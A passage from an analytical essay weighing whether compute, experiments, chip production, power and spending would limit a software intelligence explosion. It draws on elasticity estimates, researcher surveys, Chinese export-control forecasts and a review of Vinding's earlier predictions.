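Davidson and Tom Houlden used this range in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with 1.2 as their middle estimate. They put the chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These forecasts apply after full automation and depend on r, which is uncertain. Because the middle estimate is so close to 1, a fairly small error in it could mean a slowdown rather than an explosion.

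The equations above also assume that researchers are the only input. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, so the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could infer the elasticity from how far the laboratories shifted their spending towards computing.

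The first of two versions counted all of a laboratory's research compute and gave an elasticity of about 2.6. The second counted how many experiments near the size of the best current models the laboratory could run. Those models grew so quickly that a laboratory with far more chips could still run few full-sized experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.1, which is effectively zero because the model doesn't allow negative values.

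If the estimate of 2.6 is right, a fixed number of chips would hardly hold back a growing population of AI researchers, whereas an estimate of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to show which is right, because they cover only four companies over ten years, and because a laboratory that can't buy as many chips as it wants will appear to prefer researchers.

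The disagreement over what limits AI progress is mainly about whether results from small experiments hold in large models. If they do, a clever researcher can learn a great deal with a few chips, and more efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to pay for large experiments to test them. Some results carry over and others don't, and nobody has published a good measurement of how often each happens.

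### What researchers would give up

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. So losing 30 per cent of the compute seemed to them about as bad as losing 40 per cent of the people. This implies weights of about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for people in the simple formula with an elasticity of one, used earlier for people and tools.

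In Waldinger's German science departments, people had about 80 per cent of the weight, so compute seems to matter much more in an AI laboratory than facilities did in a 1930s university. By the same formula, the agents add about 23 per cent to a team's output. That is far below the twelvefold gain in the Anthropic poll, though the two companies' models and questions differ. A survey about a hypothetical trade is weak evidence for any exact number, but it makes people choose between inputs.

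Researchers also choose between inputs when they ask for resources. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that the loop speeds up when the team refining a model asks for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. Such a team believes that more thinking would help it more than more experiments. Jain's remark supports the researcher-centred view of that team's work, with machines as the researchers.

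But AI agents that do research also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The agents of the heaviest-using tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment, so a laboratory that has automated its research has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. More chips would then speed up both. Compute could limit the pace of research even if thinking were scarcer than experiments, because the agents need compute to think.

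### A laboratory that may lose its chips

Waldinger could compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities because events had removed some of each. American export controls may soon provide a similar test for compute. Chinese laboratories have rented advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, but since 19 November 2026 such data centres have needed an American licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, one of these laboratories, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

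Moonshot would lose only chips and keep its researchers, software and knowledge, so if its forecast is right, compute determines much of its pace. How much depends on the share of its computing power it would lose. If losing half of its compute halved the pace, progress would be proportional to compute. If it took a loss of three-quarters to halve the pace, progress would scale with compute to the power of 0.5, and if it took a loss of nine-tenths, to the power of about 0.3.

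The evidence has other weaknesses. It is a forecast by people who may want the rule relaxed. The number of releases is also a poor measure of progress, since a laboratory that releases half as often may make larger improvements each time. The evidence still deserves some weight, because a company planning its own releases knows what its researchers are waiting for.

METR found no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas about algorithms would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. METR's finding is consistent with Moonshot's forecast. Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, whereas Moonshot may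 lose much of its supply, so compute could limit Moonshot severely and Anthropic hardly at all.

### Experiments, factories and power

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. That requires experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a collider. Simulations help to pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so their results need checking against reality.

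Kelly's argument is strong for medicine but much weaker for AI research, where the thing being tested is a program and more chips can often shorten an experiment. Training a large model still takes weeks or months, and some steps have to follow one another, but this had not visibly slowed Anthropic by late 2026. The Indian Express reported that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each generation needed a fixed two months, a laboratory could still produce six a year. That would limit an explosion measured in weeks but allow very fast progress.

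Hardware is slower to improve than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, separates a loop in software from one in chip technology and another in chip production. AI could design better chips for existing factories to make, and later help to build more factories. Even if agents designed leading chips as quickly as Verkor forecasts, a factory would still have to make them, and new factories need buildings, machines and skilled people. AI researchers who had used up the gains available from software would have to wait for these chips and factories, as Vinding predicted for his million agents.

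Power and money also limit AI progress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, according to Mint. At Huang's price of $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, that would pay for data centres drawing about four gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. If the spending quadrupled every year, it would exceed America's GDP within four years. Cheaper computing would delay that point, but growth that fast can't last long unless AI first makes the economy much larger.

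### Vinding's forecasts against the record

In a 2023 forecast, last updated in 2024, Vinding expected the capabilities of large models to improve more slowly within a few years because of the cost of computing, the slow growth of memory and a shortage of text to train on. He thought engineers might find ways around these limits, but still considered a slowdown likely.

Capabilities have instead improved faster. The doubling time METR measures has fallen from seven months to 3.6, and Anthropic's models have improved about twice as quickly since October 2025. Commercial demand has also grown faster. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

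His reasons held up better than his conclusion. He cited an estimate that if the computing used to train the largest models kept growing at its earlier rate, training would cost more than US GDP soon after 2026. No company has spent anything near that on a model, so the growth did slow, as he expected. He also cited a forecast that companies would run short of high-quality text before 2026. The shortage did not slow progress in code and mathematics, because laboratories have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from problems that a computer can generate and mark in large numbers.

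Vinding had also argued that software and hardware advance together, so slower hardware progress should mean slower software progress. According to METR, progress at Anthropic doubled in speed although training compute grew no faster than before. This is evidence against his claim about software. It is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and nobody has yet seen how fast software improves when compute stops growing.

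His forecasts for the wider economy have held up so far. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that American or world output would more than double by 2027, and neither has come close. He also gave less than a 20 per cent chance to self-improving AI ever making the economy double in under a year. The acceleration at Anthropic bears only indirectly on that forecast, because most economic work happens outside computers, where the speed of progress still depends heavily on physical things such as Kelly's cells and Vinding's power stations.
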